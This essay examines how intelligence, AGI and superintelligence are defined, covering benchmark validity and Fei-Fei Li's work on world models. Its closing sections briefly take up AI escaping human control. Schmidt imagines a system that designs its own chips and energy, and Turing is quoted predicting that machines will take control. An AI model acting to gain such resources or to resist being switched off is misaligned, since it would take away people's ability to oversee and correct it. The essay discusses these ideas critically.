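# Defining intelligence and superintelligence: why the concepts are contested and how they shape AI research

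## What a definition of intelligence has to decide

Intelligence is a general name for mental abilities such as reasoning, learning, solving problems and adapting to new situations. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since the early twentieth century, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to build it into machines since the 1950s. Two newer terms depend on the meaning of intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human breadth of ability, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive domains. Neither psychologists nor AI researchers have agreed on a definition of intelligence, so two people can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

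Whether Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, counts as intelligent depends on the definition. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems", and chess at that level is a hard problem. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined it as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space, which is roughly what Deep Blue did. But the psychologist Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and the AI researcher Roger Schank said that it "means getting better over time". Deep Blue did not learn from its games; its engineers adjusted it between them. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reprints all four definitions. In *Universal Intelligence*, a longer paper from the same year, the AI researchers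 Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as success at achieving goals across many environments, and concluded that Deep Blue would score very low. They ranked it below a program that only keeps a table of which actions brought which rewards, because that program can pick up some regularity in almost any environment, while Deep Blue picks up none outside chess.

### Five choices

Whoever defines intelligence has to make at least five choices, and people often make some of them without saying so.

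A definition has to decide whether intelligent behaviour is enough to make something intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. It could pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person through typed conversation, but Block thought it had no intelligence at all. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, would call a look-up table intelligent if it succeeded across a huge range of environments, regardless of how it did so. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that behaviour is not enough. They separate human-level intelligence (thinking as well as people do) from human-like intelligence (thinking in the way people do), and note that a system could have either without the other. They focus on the human-like kind because they think a definition that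 covers only performance gives engineers no guidance about what to build.

A definition of intelligence must also decide whether to count what a system can do now or what it could learn to do. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) considers a language model that answers some class of problems correctly to be intelligent in that domain, even if it were frozen so that it could never learn again. Subasioglu and Subasioglu object to measuring present performance because a score reflects both a system's capacity and its exposure to the material. A competent adult can fail questions on an unfamiliar subject without being unintelligent. Likewise, a machine may fail a test because its training left the material out, or pass because its training included it.

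Definitions also differ on how many domains intelligence must cover. Ng treats intelligence as local to a task, and cites an experiment in which pigeons, after 15 to 30 days of training, classified breast-cancer slides with up to 95% accuracy. On this view, the pigeons are intelligent at reading slides, even if they can do nothing else. *Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021), from Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI (AI100), places pocket calculators and human brains on one many-dimensional spectrum, where they differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality. Anyone who requires breadth, as Legg and Hutter do, must also decide how much each domain counts.

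A definition also needs a scale for measuring intelligence. The intelligence quotient (IQ) compares people with other people. In its original form, a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120; modern tests set the average of a reference group at 100. Legg and Hutter think this is unsuitable for machines, since some machines may outperform others by orders of magnitude and the population changes with every advance in technology, so they want an absolute scale. They also object that the Turing test measures humanness, because a machine has to hide its skill at arithmetic to pass. Comparisons with humans can also be imprecise. Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and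 effort.

Finally, some people hold that intelligence requires goals, a body or consciousness. Many AI researchers include goals in the definition. Ng leaves out all three requirements, arguing that a program that generates images often has no clear goal or environment. Against requiring consciousness, Ng gives the example of a small program that solves calculus problems better than most people but that few would call conscious. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that intelligence needs a body, and responds by comparing humans only with AI systems that have senses and motor control. The consciousness requirement affects the debate most, because people who hold it will not accept any performance test as settling whether a system is intelligent.

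### What 71 definitions have in common

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence for years from dictionaries, encyclopedias, interviews and research papers, and asked readers to send more. Their published list, which is not a systematic sample, has 71 entries: 18 from reference works and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Twelve of the 18 from reference works and expert groups contain "learn" or "learning". None of those 18 mentions a goal, while nine of the 18 from AI researchers do. Psychologists often write about adjusting to one's surroundings, and several describe intelligence as a set of separate faculties, while others see a single ability.

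Legg and Hutter were more struck by the overlap among definitions, and drew out three common features. Intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Their own definition combines these features. It leaves out learning and understanding because, they reasoned, an agent would need both to succeed widely. They doubted that any definition, including their own, is objectively correct, but thought some are more concise, precise and general than others.

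The merger is not entirely neutral, because it drops conditions that some definitions on the list include. Howard Gardner's definition counts only problems and products that some culture values, and Anne Anastasi's ties intelligence to survival and advancement within a particular culture. The merger also drops L. L. Thurstone's idea that intelligence lies partly in holding back an instinctive response. A survey can show what most authors had in mind, but a majority view is not a reason to require machines to meet the same definition.

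### Letting the test define the word

The American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that "Intelligence is what the tests test." The United States Army had given intelligence tests to its recruits during the First World War, and a public quarrel followed. According to the teaching site History Matters, this was the first widespread use of such tests. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned that numerical scores make a test look like a foot rule or a pair of scales. He wrote that people had learned to isolate length and weight in anything, whether soldiers or bricks, but had not yet learned to isolate intelligence in the same way.

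Boring's line was meant as a starting point, though people often quote it as a dodge. *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* began from the observations that people differ widely in their scores and keep roughly the same rank when they repeat a test or take a different one. There was something stable to study, apparently a factor common to many abilities (psychologists now call it the general factor, or *g*). Boring proposed to identify it by the tests that detect it, until further observation allowed a wider definition. Boring's conclusions were also modest. Some competent army surgeons had scored low, but Boring saw no reason to doubt their competence, since skill and knowledge were separate from what the tests measured. Boring also wished that psychologists had picked a more technical term than "intelligence", which means much more in ordinary use.

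Boring's sentence is an operational definition, which replaces a concept with a test or measurement used to decide when the concept applies. People who otherwise disagree about intelligence can then agree on a score, but they can no longer ask whether the test measures intelligence, because it does so by definition.

Psychologists revived that question as one of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model that does well on an "intelligence" benchmark with high construct validity is in some sense intelligent, but if the validity is low, the score may be irrelevant or misleading. The paper breaks a benchmark into steps, each of which can go wrong. GSM8K, for instance, is supposed to measure multi-step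 mathematical reasoning. Its makers chose grade-school word problems with short answers as the task, and an exact match with the right answer as the metric.

Researchers can check a test's validity by looking at how its scores correlate with scores on other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. This is called convergent validity. Discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities correlate less than tests of the same ability.

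It is often unclear whether AI benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability. The rankings from one test of social bias, scored by accuracy, matched those from reasoning benchmarks more closely than those from other bias tests.

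Boring saw agreement between different tests as a sign of a common factor, and perhaps the models have one as well. Alternatively, the benchmark labels may be imprecise. The correlations alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but in both cases a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence about reasoning in particular.

### Why the disagreement lasts

The simplest explanation, suggested by Boring's regret about the word, is that rival definitions may be answers to different questions. "Intelligence" came from ordinary speech, where, as Subasioglu and Subasioglu put it, it never had a settled meaning. Chen recounts a precedent in which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied a long dispute over the definition of probability. Carnap found that scholars had two separate concepts in mind, how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis and how often an event occurs in the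 long run. Each was a good concept, and no wider concept covered both. If the same is true of intelligence, the remedy is to use more words, say one for speed of learning and another for breadth of skill.

That remedy will not work if people are competing for the word itself. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) noticed that disputes over "art" and "democracy" do not end when the parties discover that they use the word differently. Each side keeps insisting, with respectable arguments, that its own use is the proper one. Gallie illustrates this with an imaginary sport, similar to skittles, that has no points or judges. One team bowls for speed and another for direction. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they disagree about what it means to play the game best.

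For Gallie, people use a concept of this kind to praise an achievement as well as to describe it. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank differently by importance, and new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it. People who use the concept also know that others dispute their use of it. "Intelligence" fits this description fairly well. Calling a machine intelligent gives it credit, and whether it deserves that credit depends on whether one puts learning, breadth or present skill first.

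Gallie set two more conditions for separating a contested concept from a muddled one. All sides must recognise the authority of an original exemplar, as many democratic movements look back to the French Revolution, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or improve on the exemplar's achievement. Aguilera Briones, who applies Gallie's account to intelligence and AGI, claims only a partial fit and does not settle on an exemplar. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but Legg and Hutter designed their measure not to depend on humans. Without a shared exemplar, the parties may, by Gallie's test, simply be talking about different things, and Carnap's remedy is available again. Aguilera Briones relies on a narrower prediction, that evidence of capability will not end the dispute by itself. The reaction to a 2023 claim that an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI supports this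 prediction, since critics largely agreed about what the model did and argued over whether it counted.

People also change the standard once machines meet it. In *CV*, the computer scientist Larry Tesler dates his remark "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" to about 1970. Others usually misquote it as a remark about artificial intelligence. Variants were common by the 1980s, and *Quote*, Garson's posting to a mailing list on word history, lists them from 1983 onward. The best-known variant is that nobody calls it AI once it works. Garson dates it only to 2011, when Bertrand Meyer credited it to the AI pioneer John McCarthy.

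Tesler attributed this to defensive pride, arguing that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence and so conclude that whatever a machine or an animal does must be something else. A more respectable explanation is that a good test of intelligence in people may not be a good test in machines. Legg and Hutter note that people once regarded memory and arithmetic as hallmarks of intelligence, that both turned out to be trivial for machines, and that even chess largely comes down to brute-force search. Chess was a reasonable test for people because a person cannot examine some 200 million positions a second, as Deep Blue did, and has to play well by other means. The same result from a machine therefore does not support the same conclusion. This argument about construct validity is fair when critics say beforehand what else a machine would have to do, but much less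 convincing when they add the requirement only after the machine has won.

### Doing without a definition

AI100's panel thought that the lack of a precise, universally accepted definition had probably helped AI to grow, because researchers could proceed with only a rough sense of direction. This impression is hard to test, but in other sciences, too, research has come before precise definitions. Carnap called the replacement of a vague everyday concept with a more precise one "explication", and in the examples Chen takes from him, the more precise concept depended on discoveries. "Fish" once included whales and seals, until zoologists had learned enough to prefer a narrower class. Physicists came to explain temperature through the motion of molecules. Carnap thought a new definition could be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false. He judged it by how close it stayed to the old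 use, how exact and simple it was, and above all how many general laws it helped scientists to state.

The reply is a good one for research, but it does not help a judge or regulator who has to apply the word. Aguilera Briones draws roughly the right distinction: researchers can study how AI systems behave and what harm they could do without using the label "AGI", but nobody can decide whether a contract or law that depends on AGI has come into effect until someone defines the term.

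## Fei-Fei Li's account of why AI was founded

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist best known for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that helped start the current AI boom, thinks AI exists partly to find out what intelligence is. If she is right, the lack of an agreed definition is not a serious failing, because finding one is part of the field's work. In *Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li on Human-Centered AI*, a recorded conversation, she called AI as a basic science "pre-Newton".

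### What Li has said about AGI and superintelligence

In October 2025 Li joined Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, on a panel about superintelligence in Riyadh. The moderator asked whether the subject came up in her work. Li replied that when Alan Turing asked whether people could create thinking machines, he was asking about intelligence in general, so AI was "born as a field that tries to push the boundary" of what intelligence means. She called "superintelligence" a hot phrase in Silicon Valley (Moonshots Podcast, 2025, transcript). She accepted what she took to be its everyday meaning, AI that is better than any human, although Schmidt had defined it as intelligence equal to the sum of everyone's. But she pointed out that some AI already meets the everyday definition, because no person can translate among dozens of languages or knows as much about chemistry, biology and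 sport at once.

Li has come close to saying that "AGI" is a new name for AI's old goal, though she did not draw that conclusion about AGI or superintelligence on the panel. At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, she said that she did not know how AGI differed from AI. In Masters of Scale's *How to be ‘fearless’ in the AI age*, a conversation with the investor Reid Hoffman from the same year, she said that the two terms "more or less mean the same thing for me". Hoffman replied that he uses AGI to mean the AI we haven't invented yet, a definition close to Tesler's old remark. Li then defined AGI as machine intelligence that is on a par with humans and, in many cases, beyond them. She compared it to a door with several keyholes, one of which is language.

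These statements fit together only if "AI" refers to an ambition. Li sometimes uses the term that way, but she also uses it for existing technology. In a 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, she defined AI as a collection of methods and tools with statistical modelling at its heart. In that sense AI differs from AGI, since the methods already exist but a human-level machine may not. John Etchemendy, the philosopher who directed a Stanford institute with her, defined AI in the same interview as the part of computer science that tries to build machines for tasks that seem to require intelligence. He thought that John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence", would have said something similar.

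Computer History Museum's *Fei-Fei Li Talks AI* (2024) reports that Li sees a machine that thinks like a human as a "North Star" for science, but believes nobody will build one that matches everything a human is. A year later, on PBS's *Firing Line*, she called AI "very intelligent" but said it could not yet think like humans.

Her most complete statement of the purpose comes from a late 2026 interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson. According to the Chinese version in 钛媒体's *AI教母”李飞飞再泼冷水*, Li settled towards the end of college on the question of whether we can make intelligent machines, what intelligence is, and how making such machines would help us understand it. Her question combines two aims, making intelligent machines and understanding intelligence, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Engineers might build a highly capable machine and learn little about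 intelligence, just as people bred faster horses long before they knew any genetics.

### Turing's question and the game he put in its place

Li's essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025) opens with Turing asking in 1950 whether machines can think. Turing began his paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, with that question in order to replace it. He wrote that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He later called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

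Turing proposed a game instead. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another, and they communicate by typed messages. The interrogator tries to work out which is the man, while the man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later, a man takes the woman's part, and the game becomes the familiar contest between a machine and a person.

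Typing separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, so a machine isn't penalised for its looks or voice. The interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and an addition problem, which the player gets wrong after pausing for about thirty seconds. He foresaw the objection that a machine might think very differently from a person and so fail the game. He called this a very strong objection, but said that it need not trouble anyone if a machine plays well. Success therefore counts as evidence that a machine thinks, but failure doesn't show that it can't, so the game is not a full operational definition of thinking.

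Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this kind of game in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, with each judge talking to a person and a program for five minutes. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers instructed it to adopt a particular human persona. Without the persona, the figure was 36%, which still satisfies Turing's prediction because judges were right only 64% of the time. They took ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time.

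GPT-4.5 is already an old model, and its result still has not persuaded many people that the question is closed. Li made her *Firing Line* remark some months after it. One reason may be that a few lines of instructions giving the model a persona doubled its score without improving its reasoning, so much of what the game measures is how well the model can act a part.

Turing's writings partly support Li's account. He hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, an aim about as general as the one Li describes. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he also predicted that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities. But this was a forecast, and the goal in his 1950 paper is to match a person in conversation. Turing was less curious about what intelligence is than Li suggests. He wanted a question that people could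 answer without first settling that issue.

The last part of Turing's paper is closer to Li's own work. Turing suggested that programmers might write a program like a child's mind and educate it, rather than imitate an adult mind. They could start with something abstract, such as chess, or give the machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it English. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both. When Isaacson read her the passage about the child, Li replied that this is not how people build AI today, although she did not think Turing's intuition was wrong. She said that aircraft designers learned a great deal from birds but did not build a bird.

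### What the Dartmouth proposal set out to do

McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs gave the field its name in August 1955, in a proposal asking the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College the following summer. The study was based on the conjecture that every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence can in principle "be so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of the study's problems in one summer.

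They listed seven topics:

- automatic computers
- how to program a computer to use a language
- networks of artificial neurons
- a theory of how much work a calculation needs
- self-improvement
- abstractions
- randomness and creativity

The list is broad, and Li is right that a demand for generality was there from the start. Machines were to form concepts and work on problems that only humans could solve at the time. The proposal also covers some of Li's particular interests. Under "abstractions", the four proposed to look for ways a machine could form them from sensory data. Minsky, in his part of the proposal, described a machine that builds an abstract model of its environment and tries out solutions inside the model before acting. Today people would call that a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. World models are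 now the main subject of Li's research.

But the key verb in the conjecture is "simulate". The four defined the problem of artificial intelligence as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The standard is therefore human behaviour as people already judge it, which researchers are to describe and reproduce. Hardly anything in the proposal is about pushing the boundary of what intelligence means. Self-improvement comes nearest, since the four set no limit on how far a machine might improve itself, but they gave the topic only a few lines.

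McCarthy's reasons for choosing the name "artificial intelligence" had little to do with the nature of intelligence. He and Shannon had edited a volume called *Automata Studies*, and McCarthy was disappointed that most contributors sent in narrow mathematics about abstract machines. He wanted a bolder title that would make the subject harder to mistake. In a later book review, he wrote that he had also wanted to escape association with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback led by Norbert Wiener. McCarthy thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. In the Hoover interview, the host, Peter Robinson, who had known McCarthy, suspected that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term, but Etchemendy denied it. The term has not always been good marketing. Li recalled in Lenny's Podcast's *The Godmother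 of AI on jobs, robots* (2025) that some technology companies avoided the word "AI" around 2015 and 2016 because they were unsure whether it was a dirty word.

The founding texts support about half of Li's account. General machine intelligence is an old goal, and the people who popularised "AGI" in the 2000s would have agreed, since they wanted a name for the original ambition after most researchers had turned to narrower problems. That is also a reason to keep the term, because "AI" had come to cover spam filters and chess programs. Superintelligence is harder to trace to the founding texts. Turing foresaw machines more capable than people, but neither he nor the Dartmouth group made building them the aim.

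### Could AI find Newton's laws?

Li was careful with the word on the Riyadh panel because, she said, AI may already exceed people in many ways, but it is an open question whether it can ever be Newton, Einstein or Picasso. She said that no AI algorithm, given all the data we now have on the movements of celestial bodies, would be able to deduce Newton's law of motion. In her view, AI lacks a combination of creativity and abstraction.

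Schmidt agreed and offered a variant, asking whether a computer with all the knowledge of 1902 could invent relativity. His version is a fairer test because it withholds the answer. Current language models have been trained on many accounts of Newton's laws, so a model that states them may only be reproducing its training data. Schmidt's explanation was that training gives a system a fixed objective, while this kind of creativity requires changing the objective along the way.

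Two groups had already tried something close to Li's experiment. They were mainly looking for Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning*, trained a graph neural network on about thirty years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network treats each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link. For each link, it calculates a force from the distance and direction between the two bodies and from their masses, which begin as unknown numbers. The program adds up the forces on each body, divides by the body's mass to get an acceleration, and compares that with the acceleration in the data. Training adjusts the network and the masses together until the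 errors are small.

At that stage the researchers had a network that predicted orbits, but they did not have a law. To find one, they used symbolic regression, which searches combinations of simple mathematical operations for a short formula that reproduces the network's output. The search returned Newton's law of gravitation, and the method also produced good estimates of the masses.

The researchers had built in Newton's second law (acceleration is force divided by mass) and his third (the force of one body on another has an equal and opposite counterpart). They also assumed that the force does not depend on where the whole system is or which way it faces. Li spoke of the law of *motion*, but the researchers had supplied that, and the machine found the law of gravitation. The data also helped, because they came from a NASA service that calculates positions by fitting models of gravity to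 observations, and so were much cleaner than anything Newton had.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. They built almost nothing into the model, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They wanted to know whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics or some other way to get the right answers.

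They tested this by training the model a little further to give the force on a planet. A model that already represented masses, distances and forces should have learned this easily and given the right force for planets outside the new training data, but this one did not. When the researchers ran symbolic regression on its answers, they got a different formula for each sample of solar systems. The formulas looked nothing like Newton's, and one had a sine nested inside another. The model appeared to have rules of thumb that worked for predicting positions but for little else.

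Johannes Kepler used his ellipses to predict planetary positions very accurately, decades before anyone had a theory of force. The transformer seems to have got about as far, though without a formula as neat as Kepler's. This result supports Li's claim, but her claim was about any algorithm, and the result comes from one fairly small model with one training objective.

The experiments suggest that what a machine finds depends heavily on what people supply in advance. The machine found the missing equation when researchers supplied the notions of force and mass, but without them it made good predictions and found no law. Newton also built on Kepler's laws and on Galileo's work on falling bodies, which is not celestial data. Li's example may therefore require more than Newton did, and failing it would not show that a machine was less creative than he was.

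### Proofs and understanding

The panel's moderator also expected AI to be able to "solve everything" within about five years, starting with mathematics. Li respectfully disagreed. She predicted that the fundamental problems of mathematics, physics and chemistry would not all be solved in that time, a claim people can now check against events, and the two agreed to bet on it. She reasoned that people are good at coming up with new problems and will keep doing so. That makes her bet very safe, since new questions can always replace the ones machines have answered.

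Mathematics has since advanced faster than most people on either side expected. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Mathematicians had long considered the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, perhaps the most important open problem in the field.

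These results do not have the weakness that Vafa and colleagues found, which is that a model can predict orbits well for bad reasons. A proof contains its reasons, and a trained reader or a proof-checking program can check them line by line. A system probably could not settle a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for more than 160 years without some of the abstraction that Li found missing a year earlier.

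The 2026 proofs still differ from Li's Newton example in that Bernhard Riemann had already posed the problem and everyone knew what would count as a solution. Newton had no conjecture to prove and had to decide which quantities mattered and what a law of motion should look like. Li's doubt was about that kind of work, so the proofs are only indirect evidence about it. They are still evidence, though, because finding the right concepts is often a large part of proving a hard theorem.

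A month before the OpenAI release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to how AI companies were using their subject. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and colleagues (2026) accepted that AI could now solve major problems. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding, and that a race to solve famous problems as a benchmark does harm. Until recently the proxy worked well, because a person who proved a great theorem usually had to understand a good deal and could teach it to others.

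This is an argument about construct validity, like the one about chess and Deep Blue, and here the critics first granted what the machines could do. It concerns what mathematics is for and does not establish that the machines understand nothing. It also applies to Li's two aims. If AI is meant to teach us what intelligence is, a system that proves theorems for reasons nobody can explain has met the engineering aim but done little for the scientific one.

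### From ImageNet to the evolution of vision

Li's own research began with the data that machines learn from. In an interview with the Berggruen Institute, which 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026) gives in Chinese, she recalls that neuroscientists kept telling her how effortlessly people recognise objects. She wanted a machine that could recognise toasters, tigers and everything else just as easily. Researchers at the time were mostly trying to improve their algorithms, but between about 2006 and 2009 she and her students came to think that the algorithms needed more examples.

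Li's argument was about generalisation. A child who sees pictures of five cats is supposed to learn to recognise other cats, not just memorise those five. Similarly, a child who has learned to add can do sums they have never practised. A program that has seen only a few examples cannot tell which of their features matter. ImageNet was meant to supply enough variety, though senior colleagues were sceptical. It had about 15 million images sorted into 22,000 categories and labelled by people recruited online, and Li's group made it freely available.

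The test was an annual competition that used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training images. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five guesses. Li now describes the moment as the meeting of large data sets, neural networks and the graphics chips that made it practical to train the networks.

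Li told Hoffman that she had expected object recognition to take her a hundred years, and that its early arrival brought on something of a crisis. Success on the test she had set did not settle for her what it means for a machine to see, and she started to ask what vision was for. She was changing the goal of her own project and had an argument for the new one, so she looks less evasive than people often do when they raise the standard after a machine has met it.

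Li bases the argument on evolution. She says that for billions of years there were rather few species. Then, between about 540 and 530 million years ago, the number of animal species in the fossil record shot up during the Cambrian explosion. The zoologist Andrew Parker attributes this to the appearance of light-sensitive cells. An animal that cannot sense its surroundings drifts about and takes in whatever food comes near. Once some animals could see, they could hunt, and others had to hide or flee, which set off an evolutionary arms race. Li concluded that animals evolved perception to act in a three-dimensional world, not to label what is in front of them, and that intelligence grew out of the loop between perceiving and acting. In 虎嗅网's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of another interview from October 2026, she adds that intelligence has many dimensions and that its evolution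 did not begin with language.

The argument has two weak points. Parker's theory is one of several, as Li says, and others point to climate or ocean chemistry. The larger difficulty is the step from animals to machines. Even if vision came first in evolution, engineers can take a different route, as Li points out in her remark about birds and aircraft. Language models acquired their abilities in roughly the reverse order, with an enormous amount of text first and images later.

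Li could reply that her claim is narrower. She told Isaacson that anyone who wants machines with human-level understanding, reasoning and generalisation *in the real world* needs to give them perception and spatial intelligence. This claim does not depend on fossil evidence, and researchers can test it by seeing how well systems with little spatial ability perform physical tasks.

### Spatial intelligence and World Labs

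Li uses "spatial intelligence" to mean the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. *From Words to Worlds* describes it as the scaffolding of human thought, which people use when they park a car, catch a set of keys or pour coffee without looking. Li's scientific example is the discovery of DNA's structure, about which she told Hoffman, "You cannot language your way into this deduction." James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the double helix from Rosalind Franklin's flat X-ray images by building models out of metal plates and wire.

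In her November 2025 essay, Li wrote that AI was still far from human level at spatial intelligence. The best models that handled both images and text rarely did better than chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and AI-generated videos often lost coherence after a few seconds. In a talk that June, transcribed by The Singju Post, she had already said that AGI "will not be complete without spatial intelligence". A model that did well on written tests but could not find its way round a room would not meet her definition.

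Li co-founded World Labs in early 2024 to build world models. She requires such a model to do three things. It has to generate worlds with consistent geometry and physics, so that a room looks the same when the viewer turns away and back. It has to accept many kinds of input, including text, images, depth measurements and gestures. It also has to predict what the world will look like after a given action. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has also committed to world models but uses different methods.

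Each of these is harder than the equivalent for text. Developers train language models to predict the next token, roughly the next piece of a word, and Li says that nobody has found an objective for world models that is as simple and as good. Training data are also a problem because the internet's plentiful video is flat, and researchers have to recover the depth. Most current models also cut images and video into one- or two-dimensional sequences. Li thinks this makes some easy tasks needlessly difficult, such as counting the different chairs in a short clip or remembering what a room looked like an hour ago. RTFM, one of World Labs' experimental models, addresses the memory problem by storing earlier frames with their positions in space. The company's first product, Marble, turns text or images into three-dimensional scenes that people can explore and edit.

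Li told the Berggruen Institute that she would consider the main part of the problem solved if a machine could work out the whole three-dimensional world behind any photograph, or generate a room with a piano and a chair from a sentence describing it. This is a kind of operational definition, and it is more specific than most in the debate. But it is not quite precise enough to use, because a photograph does not determine what is behind the piano. A judge would have to accept any plausible answer or check the machine's answer against photographs from other angles. The definition also leaves out acting in the world, which Li herself says is the purpose of perception.

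Li claims in her essay that spatial intelligence drives human reasoning even on the most abstract topics. That may be true of people, but OpenAI's model produced its 2026 proofs in writing, from written problems, without anyone first having to solve spatial intelligence. Either machines can reason about abstract matters without the spatial intelligence that people use, or training on text and images gives them more of it than their poor scores on distance and rotation suggest. I find the first explanation likelier than Li perhaps would, but under either one her case for spatial intelligence is strongest for physical tasks.

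World Labs has also been heading in that direction. *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026) discusses its July 2026 purchase of SceniX, which works on simulation for training robots. A robot needs far more practice than it can safely get in kitchens and warehouses, and a good world model could provide that practice. Li is cautious about the timing. She told Hoffman that it took more than twenty years to get from the first self-driving car that could cross a desert to a taxi service in San Francisco, and that a car only has to avoid touching things, while a useful robot has to touch them in the right way.

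On September 28, 2026, AMD agreed to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in stock. World Labs (2026) said it wanted to expand its research and get closer to the hardware, after a year of working with AMD on training its models. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes the purchase as also a move against AMD's rival Nvidia. The sale closed in November, and Li now reports to AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su. Li had asked an audience to be careful with the word "superintelligence", but Su used it to explain the deal, saying that building the infrastructure for the coming era of superintelligence means designing chips and models together (권, 2026, *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략*).

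### Where Li sees the danger

Li calls AI a powerful tool and mostly attributes its risks to how people use it. In 2024 she argued that exaggerated talk of threats to human existence ignores that AI is a physical system, housed in data centres and tied to human society. She said the biggest risk was ignorance. On the Riyadh panel, Schmidt imagined a future system that detects that it needs more chips or energy and designs them for itself. He called this science fiction but thought it would be a great moment to see. Li responded that human dignity and agency have to stay at the centre of all such work.

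Li made similar points in interviews in 2026, telling Isaacson that nobody should label AI either pure utopia or the end of the world. According to 小小 (2026), in *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕*, she told Bloomberg in August that Silicon Valley should reflect on its part in making people afraid of AI. She has changed her position on weapons, or at least her emphasis. Gioino (2026), in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*, contrasts that statement, which she made in 2018 while at Google, with her recent view that armies will use AI as they have used every other tool. Li added that people sometimes need AI to defend peace and sometimes need to control it.

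The point about data centres is a fair reply to anyone who imagines AI as a disembodied force. It is less reassuring about a capable system that people depend on, because they would have to notice a problem in time and be willing to switch the system off. It also doesn't help that the goal is old, because if AI has always aimed at machines that match or surpass people, the danger in reaching that goal has also been there from the start. Turing saw this danger in the 1951 talk, where he predicted that machines would outstrip us and said that at some stage we should expect them to take control.

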